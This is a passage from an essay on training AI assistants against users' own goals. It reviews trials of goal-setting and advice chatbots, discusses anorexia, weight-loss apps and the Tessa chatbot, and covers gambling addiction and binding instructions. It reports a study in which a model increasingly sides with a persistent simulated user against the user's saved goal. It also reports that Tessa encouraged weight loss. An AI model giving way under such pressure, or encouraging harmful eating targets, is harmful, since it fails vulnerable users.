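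Akbulut and colleagues also found that after five days, people in the memory and unpersonalised groups felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, a possible harm that a usefulness rating wouldn't measure. The survey group didn't show the same decline. Every group used an assistant, so the trial can't establish how much of the decline came from using one. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues review, found that people were more likely to see the AI as a friend when it remembered past chats, but its memory had no measurable effect on their social and emotional health.

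Both trials personalised the assistant with facts about the user. Knowing that someone has two sisters and dislikes conflict is different from knowing what they want help becoming, so these results are weak evidence of how an assistant given a goal by its user would perform. They do show that whether users like such an assistant wouldn't be enough to judge how well it works.

### Goals that people feel are their own

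Ownership matters because the user has to act on the goal after the conversation ends. *Optimized but Unowned* asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year, then randomly assigned them to write three goals of their own or to receive three that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection. The second group had to retype the model's goals word for word, so that both groups did some typing.

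The model's goals averaged 4.69 out of 5 on a standard checklist of whether a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, compared with 3.70 for the participants' own goals. But people with the model's goals felt less ownership of them, averaging 4.19 out of 7 compared with 6.22 for people with their own goals, a very large difference of 1.38 standard deviations. They also felt less confident of achieving their goals.

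Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step toward two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with the model's goals. Participants who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, although the model's versions contained more numbers and deadlines that might have served as reminders.

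In the researchers' statistical model, ownership accounted for about a third of the difference in action. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their general abilities, who might be especially tempted to let an assistant write a goal for them.

The experiment doesn't show why people felt so little ownership. They may have resented having someone else write the goals, or the goals may simply have been wrong for them. Participants had reflected on the past year, not on what they wanted next, so the model had to guess their goals. Those given the model's goals agreed less strongly that each goal "reflects what I truly want", averaging 4.92 out of 7 against 6.30. Either explanation would be a problem for a developer who inferred wellbeing goals from chat histories and presented them to users as finished.

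The result is weaker evidence against assistants that help users word their goals. Participants couldn't edit the model's goals or ask for new ones, and few people would use an assistant that way. The follow-up measure was also lenient, since one self-reported step toward "get fit by June" may not lead to getting fit.

### Making progress

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested an assistant that asked questions and worked out goals with the user. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to one of three groups. The first group typed in three goals for the coming month. The second spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their background, what energised them and their priorities before entering their goals. The third covered similar ground in a conversation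 averaging about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach running on Claude Sonnet.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results later. After two weeks, participants rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the 323 people in the final analysis, the average rating was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help.

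The coach's advantage over no help was 0.33 standard deviations, a modest effect that was unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage over the questionnaire was only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. All three groups averaged below the midpoint of the scale, so even the coached group didn't, on the whole, agree that they had made much progress.

Dropout may have made the questionnaire look more effective than it was. Of the 84 people who abandoned the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, probably because of the compulsory 20 minutes, and those who stayed may have been more persistent. Even so, a developer who wants to help users make progress should compare any new assistant with a good form, which costs almost nothing to run.

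The coach did make people feel more answerable for their goals. Schimpf and colleagues estimate how much this mattered by multiplying two numbers. Compared with the questionnaire, the coach raised felt accountability by 0.51 points, and each additional point of accountability went with 0.29 points more progress:

0.51 × 0.29 ≈ 0.15

The researchers interpret the 0.15 as the extra progress that came through accountability. This is plausible, but they randomised who got the coach, not who felt accountable. People already determined to succeed may have felt more accountable and made more progress. The trial also didn't establish the difference that this calculation partly explains, because total progress was only 0.11 points higher with the coach than with the questionnaire.

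Another finding complicates the argument from second-order desires. The researchers measured *self-concordance*, which is high when people pursue a goal out of interest or because they value it, and low when they pursue it because of guilt or outside pressure. The coach didn't raise self-concordance, and people with more self-concordant goals made no more progress than others. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that two weeks may be too short for the difference to matter. A person can also make quick progress on a goal they pursue out of guilt, though that progress might do them little good.

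Leon was a career coach, but its instructions were to follow the user's own priorities. About 40% of the goals in its group had nothing to do with work, compared with 13% in the unaided group and 11% in the questionnaire group. Among the people Leon coached, those who set at least one such goal had higher self-concordance. These analyses were exploratory and relied on a language model to sort the goals, but they suggest that a developer who decides in advance which part of life a goal should cover may miss what users care about.

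How much people liked the first session was only weakly related to their later progress. Right after that session, people were more willing to recommend the coach than the questionnaire, by 0.52 standard deviations, but two weeks later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Across all three groups, early willingness to recommend correlated with later progress at 0.30, so it could account for only about 9% of the variation in progress (0.30 squared).

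### When the assistant drifts from the goal

Leon helped people set goals, then left them to pursue those goals on their own. An assistant serving a goal for months would also need to keep considering it when the user argues against it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested this with 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. In one, a person who wants to avoid injury is drawn to extreme workouts.

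For ten rounds, one copy of Qwen3 235B defended the goal while another played the user and argued for the preference. The defender had instructions to hold its position or reconsider it in light of the counterarguments. After each round, a judge model checked whether the defender's reply still served the goal.

The defender increasingly sided with the preference. The reported coefficient implies that the odds rose by about 42% per round. For example, if one in ten replies sided with the preference in the first round, about seven in ten would by the tenth.

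Kelley and Riedl then varied the information given to the defender. A profile of the user's age, work and personality made no clear difference. But when the simulated user argued from invented personal experience, the odds of siding with the preference were roughly 4.6 times as high as with impersonal arguments.

People writing to an assistant at midnight tend to argue from personal experience. They are more likely to write "the last time someone replied like this, they left me a week later" than "I would prefer an interpretation". If real assistants respond to such messages as Qwen did, a saved goal would have the least effect in the conversations where the user most needs it.

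Real assistants may not give in this often. The simulated user never stopped pushing, and the researchers ran the ten-round test on only one model. In their separate tests of single replies to personal questions, that model was the most deferential and validating of nine. Having information about the user also had a benefit in those tests, making eight of the nine models more likely to challenge how the person had framed the problem.

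The scoring also treats every move toward the preference as a failure, even when moving would be right. If a runner says that a physiotherapist has cleared them for harder training, an assistant that keeps recommending gentle jogs isn't serving the goal of avoiding injury any better. This is a measurable form of Lang's Anchoring Problem, but the measurement doesn't distinguish good reasons from persuasive excuses. A better test would include both and check whether the assistant changes its position only for the good reasons.

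### Following advice without being better off

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured wellbeing directly. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their own health, career or relationships with an assistant given one of eight sets of instructions. A control group talked about hobbies. Everyone filled in questionnaires before and after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later. The researchers combined ten measures, including mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction, into a single score.

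In the personal-advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice that a judge model rated as highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

Their wellbeing didn't improve more than the hobby group's. Immediately after the conversation it was slightly lower, by 0.09 on the combined score, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. At follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. That range is consistent with a very small benefit over talking about hobbies, but not a large one.

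The results look better if we consider only the people who received personal advice. Those who followed it rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is about.

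When the assistant had details about the user and their problem, 77.7% of users followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher, by 0.05. However, their wellbeing was no higher than in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think the details probably offset the negative effect of discussing a problem instead of producing a real gain.

The trial can't show that AI advice is useless. It had no group that went without a conversation, and the hobby chatbot gave advice too, about 0.4 pieces per exchange. It tested one conversation with a model from May 2024, far behind today's, and a filter replaced replies it flagged as harmful. Participants also didn't give the assistant a standing goal.

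The trial does undermine the inference from "the user did what the assistant suggested" to "the user is better off". If an assistant suggests that the midnight user leave their phone in the kitchen and they do, a rubric could count this as success. It would take a separate measurement to find out whether they then sleep or lie awake thinking about the phone.

### The trial that is still missing

None of these studies trained an assistant on its users' own goals, and none followed people for longer than about three weeks. Khambatta and colleagues trained a recommender on inferred ideals. Blair and colleagues built personal reward models but didn't use them to train an assistant. The two experiments in which people pursued personal goals didn't measure overall wellbeing, and the trial that measured it most thoroughly didn't ask people to set a goal.

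Anderson and colleagues explain that developers rarely train on outcomes like these because they seldom find out whether a conversation changed anything in a person's life. If they do find out, weeks later, they have to work out which of perhaps hundreds of replies caused the change.

A randomised trial could avoid part of this problem because it only needs to compare groups of people, not individual replies. One group could use an ordinary assistant, another could use the same assistant with the user's goal saved as an instruction, and a third could use an assistant trained on scores against users' goals. Everyone should write a goal first, since the questionnaire group in Schimpf and colleagues' trial did nearly as well as the coached group. The researchers could track liking, ownership, progress and wellbeing separately for about six months.

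The trial would have to be large if the benefit is small. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the expected difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.33, like the coach's effect on progress, takes about 147 people per group. If the effect on wellbeing were only 0.05, each group would need 6,400, before allowing for dropouts. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many far more easily than a university laboratory could.

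## Eating disorders, where the harmful goal may be endorsed

The goal-setting trials treated progress toward a goal as a good outcome, which was reasonable for people who wanted to change jobs or get fit. But people with anorexia nervosa keep their weight dangerously low, and for them progress toward a goal can be fatal. Many of them don't see wanting to be thin as a problem. Clinicians call such a disorder *ego-syntonic*. Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, explains that the patient endorses the symptoms on reflection and finds they fit her considered goals and values.

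Suppose Nora, a user with an eating disorder, saves this instruction: "I want to stay in control of my eating. When I'm about to give in, remind me why I started." One evening she is hungry and asks for a pasta recipe. Eating would do her good, but her second-order volition, which is to resist her hunger, supports the illness. This reverses the case of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wanted to resist a craving that was harming him. A judge model that graded the assistant on Nora's saved goal would give it a high score for talking her out of dinner.

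Not everyone with anorexia is like Nora. Gadsby notes in *Anorexia Nervosa, Body Dissatisfaction, and Problematic Beliefs* that some patients don't want to be thin at all, and that others may want it without valuing it, as someone determined to quit smoking wants a cigarette. A self-set goal would probably help the latter group, because they could ask for support in resisting the desire. The difficulty is with people who want to be thin and also value it.

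### What patients told interviewers

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents for *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), to learn how patients think about these decisions. The patients also took a standard test of their competence to make them. The interviews revealed difficulties in thinking and changes in values. One patient, whom Gadsby quotes, called thinness "the most important thing in my life" and ranked it well above relationships. The researchers concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways that the usual legal criteria miss. For example, a patient can fully understand that she might die and still care more about being thin.

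In *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 with current or recent anorexia. All of them thought doctors should override a refusal of treatment when necessary to save a life. Many had resisted treatment and were grateful for it in hindsight. Most didn't think formal compulsion would help when life wasn't at risk, because they believed recovery takes some cooperation from the patient.

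Many participants said that anorexia can make people less able to decide about treatment because the disorder can feel like part of who they are, involves a struggle over control, changes what they value, and makes risks hard to think about.

The same researchers also wrote about identity, again drawing on interviews with 29 women treated in southern England. According to The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011), they hadn't asked about a "real" or authentic self, but almost all the women brought it up. Many saw the anorexia as separate from that self, and some described a power struggle between the two. "It feels like there's two of you inside," one said. The researchers don't think this alone shows a lack of capacity or justifies overriding a refusal of treatment. But they warn clinicians against simply accepting a refusal, because a patient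 may be in serious conflict without saying so.

Nora's saved instruction might therefore express only one side of a conflict, or it might express what she thinks after years of thought. The wording would be the same in either case.

### The counterexample

The case against relying on endorsement runs as follows:

1. Nora wants to be thinner, wants that desire to prevail over her hunger, and still approves of it after thinking it over.
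2. Her goal meets the conditions that seemed to earn a self-set goal more deference. She has held it for years, can explain what she sees in it, and feels that giving in to hunger costs her something she cares about.
3. An assistant that serves this goal well will help her starve.
4. Starving leaves her worse off.
5. So an assistant can serve a goal that the user reflectively endorses and leave her worse off.

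Someone who thinks wellbeing consists only in getting what one most wants could deny the fourth premise, but would then have to accept that successfully starving oneself might be good for a person who wanted to. Most people who reply to the argument instead deny the first premise, claiming that Nora doesn't really endorse the goal or that her endorsement doesn't count.

### Fuller reflection

One reply is that Nora would drop the goal if she knew the facts. This fits some patients well. Gadsby cites research in which people with anorexia picked their ideal body from a set of silhouettes, and many were already thinner than the one they picked, so losing more weight would take them further from their own ideal.

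But telling them so is often ineffective. Gadsby suggests that their own experiences give them misleading evidence. In experiments, people with anorexia turn their shoulders to pass through gaps they could walk straight through, and judge bodies thinner than theirs to be larger. If a hundred small experiences a day suggest to Nora that she is large, a sentence from an assistant won't outweigh them. She can hear the relevant fact and still keep her goal, unlike Railton's homesick traveller, who stopped wanting milk once he learned what it would do to him.

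Other patients judge their size accurately. One whom Gadsby quotes could always see that she was getting too thin. For others, their ideal size may shrink as they lose weight, much as a person's ideal income can rise with their earnings. The imagined better-informed selves of these patients would need different priorities as well as corrected beliefs.

Evans considers a similar hope about therapy, that with enough time and a good relationship the patient will come to see that her anorexic values don't fit her idea of a good life. In a sense, she would then have endorsed recovery all along. Evans replies that this is an empirical prediction, and that the evidence suggests otherwise for people with severe, long-lasting anorexia. A developer can still insist that Nora would reject the goal under ideal conditions, but then "what she would endorse" means roughly what a healthy person would endorse,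 and nothing Nora says could count against the developer's claim.

### Conflict with her other values

A more promising reply appeals to Nora's other values. *The ability to value*, a paper on decision-making capacity, points out that many patients value thinness very highly but also don't want to die or suffer the worst physical effects of starvation. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values*, an interview study, a woman called Laura described how food and thinness kept her from her great passion, though she valued creativity and hard work. An assistant could raise such a conflict without telling the user that her values are wrong.

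Clinicians have a method for such conversations, *values-based medicine*, which builds the patient's values into the aims of treatment. Evans describes an artist, Diane, who stopped taking lithium for bipolar disorder because it dulled her experience of colour. She and her psychiatrist agreed that she could stay off it if a friend would prompt her to get short-term medication when she next became hypomanic. The compromise worked because both of them wanted to control her symptoms.

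Evans argues that the method can't work in the same way when a patient values the symptoms themselves. If the clinician discusses the patient's values in order to change them, this brings back the paternalism that the method was meant to avoid. If the clinician builds those values into treatment without trying to change them, the treatment serves a harmful goal. Some patients will discover that they care more about their health than about being thin, but Evans sets those cases aside because the conflict was never very deep.

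The cases Evans sets aside matter a great deal for an assistant, because it talks with people at every stage, including many whose commitment to thinness is recent or half-hearted. Asking about their other values might be enough for some of them. But the reply doesn't cover everybody, because a conflict between values doesn't determine which one a person should give up. Laura could make her values consistent by recovering or by giving up her art.

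### Starvation and impaired judgement

Starvation may explain why some people endorse the goal. In the same interview study, four participants had trouble identifying their values at all, and one, Sarah, suggested her very low weight might be a cause. Many of the women Tan and Stewart's team interviewed thought that a person close to death from anorexia can't make her own decisions. If they are right, a person who writes a goal in that condition hasn't properly considered it.

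This probably excuses an assistant from serving some of the most dangerous goals, but fewer than one might expect. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia, who had been ill for an average of 8.6 years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full mental capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. A standard test gave similar totals. Regaining weight doesn't always restore a patient's judgement, so starvation can't fully explain the impairment.

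*A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the objection that it is circular to treat wanting to starve as proof of incapacity, because this presumes incapacity from the presence of anorexia. Someone might treat it as proof because they think the tests are too crude, but then nobody engages with the patient's reasons. Nora could pass every test of reasoning and still have no way to show that she had thought about her goal.

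### What recovered patients think

Patients' later gratitude seems to be better evidence, because it comes from the patients themselves. One woman told Tan and Stewart's team that without forced treatment she would have starved herself to death and missed the happier life she now expected. On reflection, she appears to endorse the treatment rather than the goal it overrode.

The interviews can't show how common this is. The researchers recruited through treatment centres, so they were unlikely to reach people who avoid treatment and couldn't reach those who had died. Treatment also tends to change how patients describe the disorder. *Externalizing your eating disorder* (Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues, 2021) explains that an important part of therapy is helping patients see anorexia as an outside influence instead of part of their identity. When a recovered patient says that the illness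 was never really her, she may be reporting a discovery or a way of thinking that her therapist taught her.

The same difficulty arose with the assistant that made its user prefer chatting with it in the evenings to seeing friends, and then earned that user's approval. There are reasons to trust the recovered patients more. They are no longer starving, they have experienced both illness and recovery, and most have regained other things they cared about. But a developer who relies on these reasons is judging whether the ill or the recovered self is better placed to decide. An assistant would also have to act on Nora's approval years before she gives it, without knowing whether she ever will.

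### The risk of calling a goal a symptom

A developer might prefer the shorter answer that Nora's goal is a symptom and so isn't hers. Many clinicians think this way. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of respondents agreed that a refusal of treatment comes from the anorexia and doesn't fully reflect the patient's true wishes.

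Psychiatry has misused this kind of reasoning. An essay for the Prindle Institute gives the example of drapetomania, a supposed mental illness that some psychiatrists from the American South attributed to enslaved Africans in the nineteenth century. Its main symptom was a strong desire to escape. The essay concludes that anyone who calls a value pathological needs a strong justification.

Tan and her colleagues propose checking whether the value and the disorder occur together. Almost everyone who intensely values thinness has an eating disorder diagnosis, and they didn't hold the value before the disorder. This test is better than labelling any value a clinician dislikes as disordered, and it wouldn't class people who fled slavery as ill, since people everywhere value freedom. However, clinicians diagnose anorexia partly from a patient's refusal to be a healthy weight, so some of the overlap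 follows from the definition. Religious converts can also acquire intense values that hardly anyone outside the faith shares, which isn't a reason to infer that they are ill.

Clinicians also apply the idea inconsistently. Takimoto (2022, *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*) gave doctors who treat eating disorders a description of a patient refusing treatment. In Japan, 23% thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide appropriately, compared with 32% in Britain and 35% in the United States. Doctors who thought this put more weight on the patient's pathological values. If specialists disagree this much, a judge model told to ignore goals that "come from a disorder" would probably apply the rule inconsistently, and might also apply it to people without a disorder, such as fasting monks and long-distance runners.

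None of the replies deals with every case like Nora's. A firmer reason for the assistant to refuse is that the target would seriously injure her. That reason holds whether her wish is authentic or a symptom, so the assistant doesn't have to tell her that she doesn't mean what she wrote. But a developer who adopts it can no longer hold that a user's endorsement settles what benefits her, because physical harm counts even when she accepts it.

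An assistant's refusal to help Nora lose weight also needs much less justification than the practices philosophers of medicine usually debate, because it doesn't force her to do anything. Tarasenko-Struc, in *The Thin End of the Wedge*, asks how doctors could be justified in force-feeding patients who have the capacity to refuse. Hawkins, in *Why Even a Liberal Can Justify Limited Paternalistic Intervention in Anorexia Nervosa*, defends some coercion even though most adults with anorexia meet the usual criteria for capacity.

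### A weight-loss app that accepted the goals

Some software has served goals like Nora's for years. *Desire to Be Underweight* (Eikey, Reddy and colleagues, 2017) studied a popular weight-loss app, using the pseudonym DropPounds to protect the app's users. People entered their height, current weight, target weight and how fast they wanted to lose weight, and the app worked out a daily food budget. The researchers used 2012 profile data from the company, which covered 18,601 adults after they removed unusable records.

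Of these, 1,261 people, or 6.8%, had set a target that would make them underweight, and all but 23 identified as female. More than half (671) had started at a healthy weight, and about a third (406) were already underweight. Nobody who started underweight had set a goal of reaching a healthy weight. An underweight target doesn't establish that someone has an eating disorder, and some people with eating disorders set targets in the healthy range, so these figures don't measure how common eating disorders were among the app's users.

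The researchers then searched the app's forum for posts about eating disorders. Only 97 of the 1,261 had written any, and 13 had described how the app affected their disordered eating.

| What the user said about the app | Users |
|---|---|
| It reduced disordered eating | 8 |
| It made disordered eating worse | 4 |
| Both | 1 |

The 13 users chose to post and are about 1% of those with underweight targets, so their reports don't establish that the app helped twice as many people as it harmed. Even in a representative sample, if users were equally likely to report help or harm, 12 one-sided reports would split at least 8 to 4 in favour of help about one time in five.

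All seven users whose entries named bingeing among their problems said that the app helped, often because logging food made them more aware of what they ate. Of the other six, just one said only that it helped. She had by far the lowest weight for her height in the group, and her target was to return to her starting weight. Her report may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that she was better off.

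Eikey and colleagues offer other reasons for caution. In earlier interviews, women with eating disorders often said that they saw nothing wrong with a weight-loss app at first and recognised the harm only later. Forum members also valued healthy weight loss, so they may have presented themselves accordingly. Some wrote that they needed to gain weight to recover but had weight-loss targets in their private profiles. An assistant could face the same contradiction between what a user says in conversation and what she has saved in her settings. It would be a mistake to treat the saved number as the real goal merely because it is easier to measure.

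One user complained that the app had turned her choices into a dangerously low budget, which she had followed, and blamed its "cold calculation". The app had done what she asked, and a user who went beyond such a target would earn the highest score on a goal attainment scale. By contrast, an app in the earlier interviews didn't let anyone set a budget below a fixed minimum. This protective limit requires no judgement about whether the user's wish is authentic.

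### Chatbots, from Tessa to JEM

A chatbot's conversation is harder to limit than a number in a form. The developers of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, had described it as *rule-based*, meaning that it followed scripts written in advance. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, report that it also contained a proprietary AI algorithm for more varied replies. When a user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. In 2023 the public version gave dietary advice and encouraged weight loss, and the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended it.

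Tessa had been through a randomised trial. Burger and Ghosh (2025), in *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, take the episode as evidence that even a trial can leave flaws undetected. Sharp and colleagues add that results from a rule-based chatbot may not apply to an AI one, and that results from one version of the software may not apply to the next. A developer who tested an assistant on users' wellbeing goals would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

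Tessa's advice might have been unremarkable in another context. Burger and Ghosh give the example of frequent exercise, which a general practitioner might praise but which can be a compulsion in someone with anorexia. A general benefit rubric that rewarded an assistant for encouraging exercise would therefore make it worse for Nora.

General-purpose chatbots of the same period were cautious but missed things. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, wrote scripts for ten fictitious children aged 10 or 15. Some were curious about weight or dieting and others were upset. Two had signs of an eating disorder. They wanted to lose weight quickly and secretly, although health professionals had told them they were underweight. The researchers ran each script once through ChatGPT 3.5 and once through Claude-instant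 between December 2023 and January 2024.

Both chatbots discouraged drastic measures, talked about health more than appearance, and suggested speaking to trusted adults or professionals. But they gave lists of advice without asking for more information, some of the advice encouraged eating less, and neither chatbot directed the children to regulated services such as the NHS. Each script was run only once, which is too few to estimate a failure rate, and both models are now long out of date.

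*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a September 2026 review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues, still draws on this study for its evidence about how chatbots answer adolescents' questions on eating. The review describes the literature on eating disorders as relatively small and cites work showing that generative AI can reinforce the stereotype that eating disorders affect only young white women or people with certain bodies. An assistant with that bias might treat Nora's goal as a warning sign but help a young man pursue the same one.

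JEM, a chatbot for body image and eating disorder education, is more restricted. It is rule-based and guides users through short exercises drawn from psychotherapy. Sharp (2026) evaluated it over six months of public use in Australia and Canada. The 230 people who answered the main survey were generally satisfied and rated its usability at 86.5 out of 100 in Australia and 89.5 in Canada. In other surveys, taken immediately before and after an exercise, changes in mood and body image ranged from very small to large.

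These results suggest that people who choose such a tool find it pleasant to use and may feel better straight afterwards. Users volunteered for the surveys, there was no comparison group, and Sharp helped develop the chatbot. The surveys also didn't measure whether anyone's eating improved. Still, users can't persuade a scripted chatbot to set a target, which is an advantage over Tessa.

### Declining the target and helping with the rest

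OpenAI's approach to the angry email is to raise the problem and then respect the user's decision. That isn't enough for Nora, because the assistant would mention the danger and then help her eat less. A flat refusal would avoid that harm but wouldn't address whatever she hoped to gain.

Patients describe many such hopes. Gadsby reports that thinness can stand for accomplishment, self-worth or uniqueness. One woman in the 2010 interviews said the disorder disgusted but also comforted her. An assistant can ask Nora what staying in control does for her. If she says everything else feels chaotic, it could help her sort out an overdue assignment or a difficult conversation with her landlord. If she wants relief from feeling worthless, it could help her get through the evening and work out what to say to a friend or a doctor.

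A developer could grade this with a rubric that combines a protective limit with Nora's own purposes:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says openly which part of the goal it won't help with | +2 |
| Asks what the goal is meant to give her | +2 |
| Offers practical help with that | +3 |
| Sets, tracks or encourages a harmful eating or weight target | −5 |

As before, a reply's score is its points divided by the positive total of 7. A reply that meets the first three criteria and avoids the fourth scores 1. A bare refusal scores 2/7, or about 0.29. A sympathetic reply that asks about Nora's reasons and offers help, but then suggests a "sensible" version of the target, scores (2 + 3 − 5)/7, or 0. Nora could revise what the assistant helps her with but couldn't remove the last row.

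Evans might object that asking about her purposes is a gentle way of manipulating her values. It would be if the assistant hid its reasons or kept raising the subject until she gave in. Being open about the refusal makes manipulation less likely. The 2010 interviews give some support for openness, because the patients cared most about their relationship with the people treating them, more than about whether those people had restricted their choices. But those relationships were with parents and clinicians, and it isn't clear that software could earn the same trust.

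This approach can go wrong in other ways. Some people control their work as harshly as their food, so a strict study timetable might feed the same habit. Nora might also take her target to an app that accepts it. An assistant can't prevent that, but it can remain available for her to talk about what happened.

The best time to explain the limit is when she saves the instruction. The assistant can tell her then that it won't remind her not to eat, and ask what she would like help with instead. When she later asks for a pasta recipe, it should just give her one.

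## Addiction, and binding instructions given in advance

Nora's saved goal was dangerous, while her request for pasta was healthy. In addiction, the saved goal is usually the healthy one. A man who has gambled away his savings wants to stop and says so most mornings, but still places a bet on Saturday night. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he identifies with his desire to stop even though he acts on the other one. An assistant that served his stated goal would probably do him good, so addiction often supports the case for self-set goals.

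Economists define addiction by two features, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain in *Digital addiction*. *Habit formation* means that using something today makes a person use more of it later. A *self-control problem* means that a person intends to cut down but doesn't follow through.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, surveyed smokers in the Philippines before offering some of them help to quit. Of the 781 who got the offer, 73% wanted to quit at some time in their lives, but only 18% wanted to quit now. Someone who always wants to quit later may never do it, unless they can do something today that still binds them when the craving comes. For an assistant, this raises the question of whether a user's earlier instruction should override a later one.

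### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of *self-binding* in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people bind themselves when they act to make it more likely that they will carry out another decision later. Users bind themselves when they give an assistant an instruction they want it to follow even against their later wishes.

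The economist Thomas Schelling collected everyday examples of ways people bind themselves in advance, such as putting the alarm clock across the room. He also described a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing to their drug use and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address his to the board that licensed him. The clinic tested patients at random times and posted the letter if a test was positive. Schelling saw that a promise to oneself is hard to enforce, because the person who made it can also let himself off. The letter avoids this problem because the clinic controls whether it is sent.

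Ulysses' crew held firm partly because they couldn't hear him. An assistant reads every plea, and in Kelley and Riedl's simulations the model gave way much more often when the user argued from personal experience. A developer who wants a strong binding to hold should therefore enforce it where possible with ordinary software that the user can't persuade, such as a program that switches off the betting tool.

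### Five strengths of binding

Suppose Daniel, who gave up gambling four months ago, saves this instruction on a Tuesday morning: "Never help me with bets, even if I ask." On Saturday night he asks which three matches would make a good accumulator, a bet that pays out only if every pick wins. The table lists five ways the assistant could apply his instruction, from weakest to strongest.

| Strength | What the assistant does | How Daniel can still get tips |
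|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Mentions the instruction, then gives the tips | He reads on |
| Required confirmation | Asks whether he wants to set the instruction aside | He says yes |
| Delay | Declines for 24 hours | He waits and asks again |
| Lockout | Declines until a date he chose on Tuesday | He waits for the date |
| Key held by another person | Declines until his sister agrees | He persuades his sister |

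A reminder helps if Daniel has forgotten the instruction, which is unlikely after four months of thinking about little else. Having to confirm makes him admit that he is breaking his own rule, which may be enough to stop him when the urge is weak. But both take only seconds, and he is in the same state of mind afterwards.

A delay gives the craving time to fade before the person decides. Economists can model temptation as a term added to the value a person places on an option. When calm, Daniel values betting an amount *x* at *u*(*x*). On Saturday night, he chooses as if its value were *u*(*x*) + γ*x*, where γ measures how strongly the bet tempts him. To use invented numbers, if a bet is worth −20 to him when calm and temptation adds 30, he acts as if it were worth 10, and he bets. If the temptation halves every half hour and he can't get any tips for two hours, it adds only 30/16, or about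 2, by the end of the wait. He then acts as if the bet were worth about −18, and he doesn't bet.

The same wait does little harm to a request that doesn't depend on temptation. If Daniel writes about football and his editor wants the odds in Monday's article, getting them on Sunday night is just as useful to him as getting them on Saturday. The wait would be a problem if the article were due in an hour. Delay also fails if the craving outlasts it, as it might for someone who has just lost a lot of money and is desperate to win it back.

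A lockout stays in place through a long craving, but it also blocks the article. If Daniel's sister holds the key, she can listen to his reason for wanting the article and allow it. This is the strongest arrangement because it needs no end date and Daniel can never undo it alone. But she has to take his calls, and he may wear her down.

People may also choose a weaker binding than they need. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment on phone use consistently underestimated their future use. If Daniel expects Saturday's temptation to add 10 when it will add 30, he may think on Tuesday that a reminder will be enough.

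The benefit rubric has to include whatever strength Daniel chooses. An assistant fails him if it refuses to give tips when he asked only for a reminder, or if it gives them on Saturday when he asked for a day's delay, even if he is grateful at the time. His instruction also needs a scope, as the midnight user's did, because "bets" might or might not cover fantasy football.

### OpenAI's rule on earlier and later instructions

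OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec deals with a milder version of Daniel's case. As Mowshowitz describes it, a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later says "order me a lava cake", the model checks with them first. If they acknowledge the earlier instruction and ask for the cake anyway, the model orders it. This follows from a more general rule, also in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), that a later instruction replaces an earlier one with the same level of authority.

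In the ranking above, this is a required confirmation. It protects a user who has forgotten the instruction, and it stops the model from guessing that a request for cake was meant to cancel the instruction. It offers little protection against a strong craving, because a user who knows the rule can put the override in the request itself and skip the confirmation.

Mowshowitz calls this a valid option but wants a firmer way to "tie yourself to the mast". He thinks users should be able to set a rule that they can't override later, or at least one that is considerably harder to override. This is a good objection, because OpenAI's rule protects Daniel's ability to change his mind at any moment but prevents him from deciding on Tuesday that a change of mind on Saturday shouldn't count.

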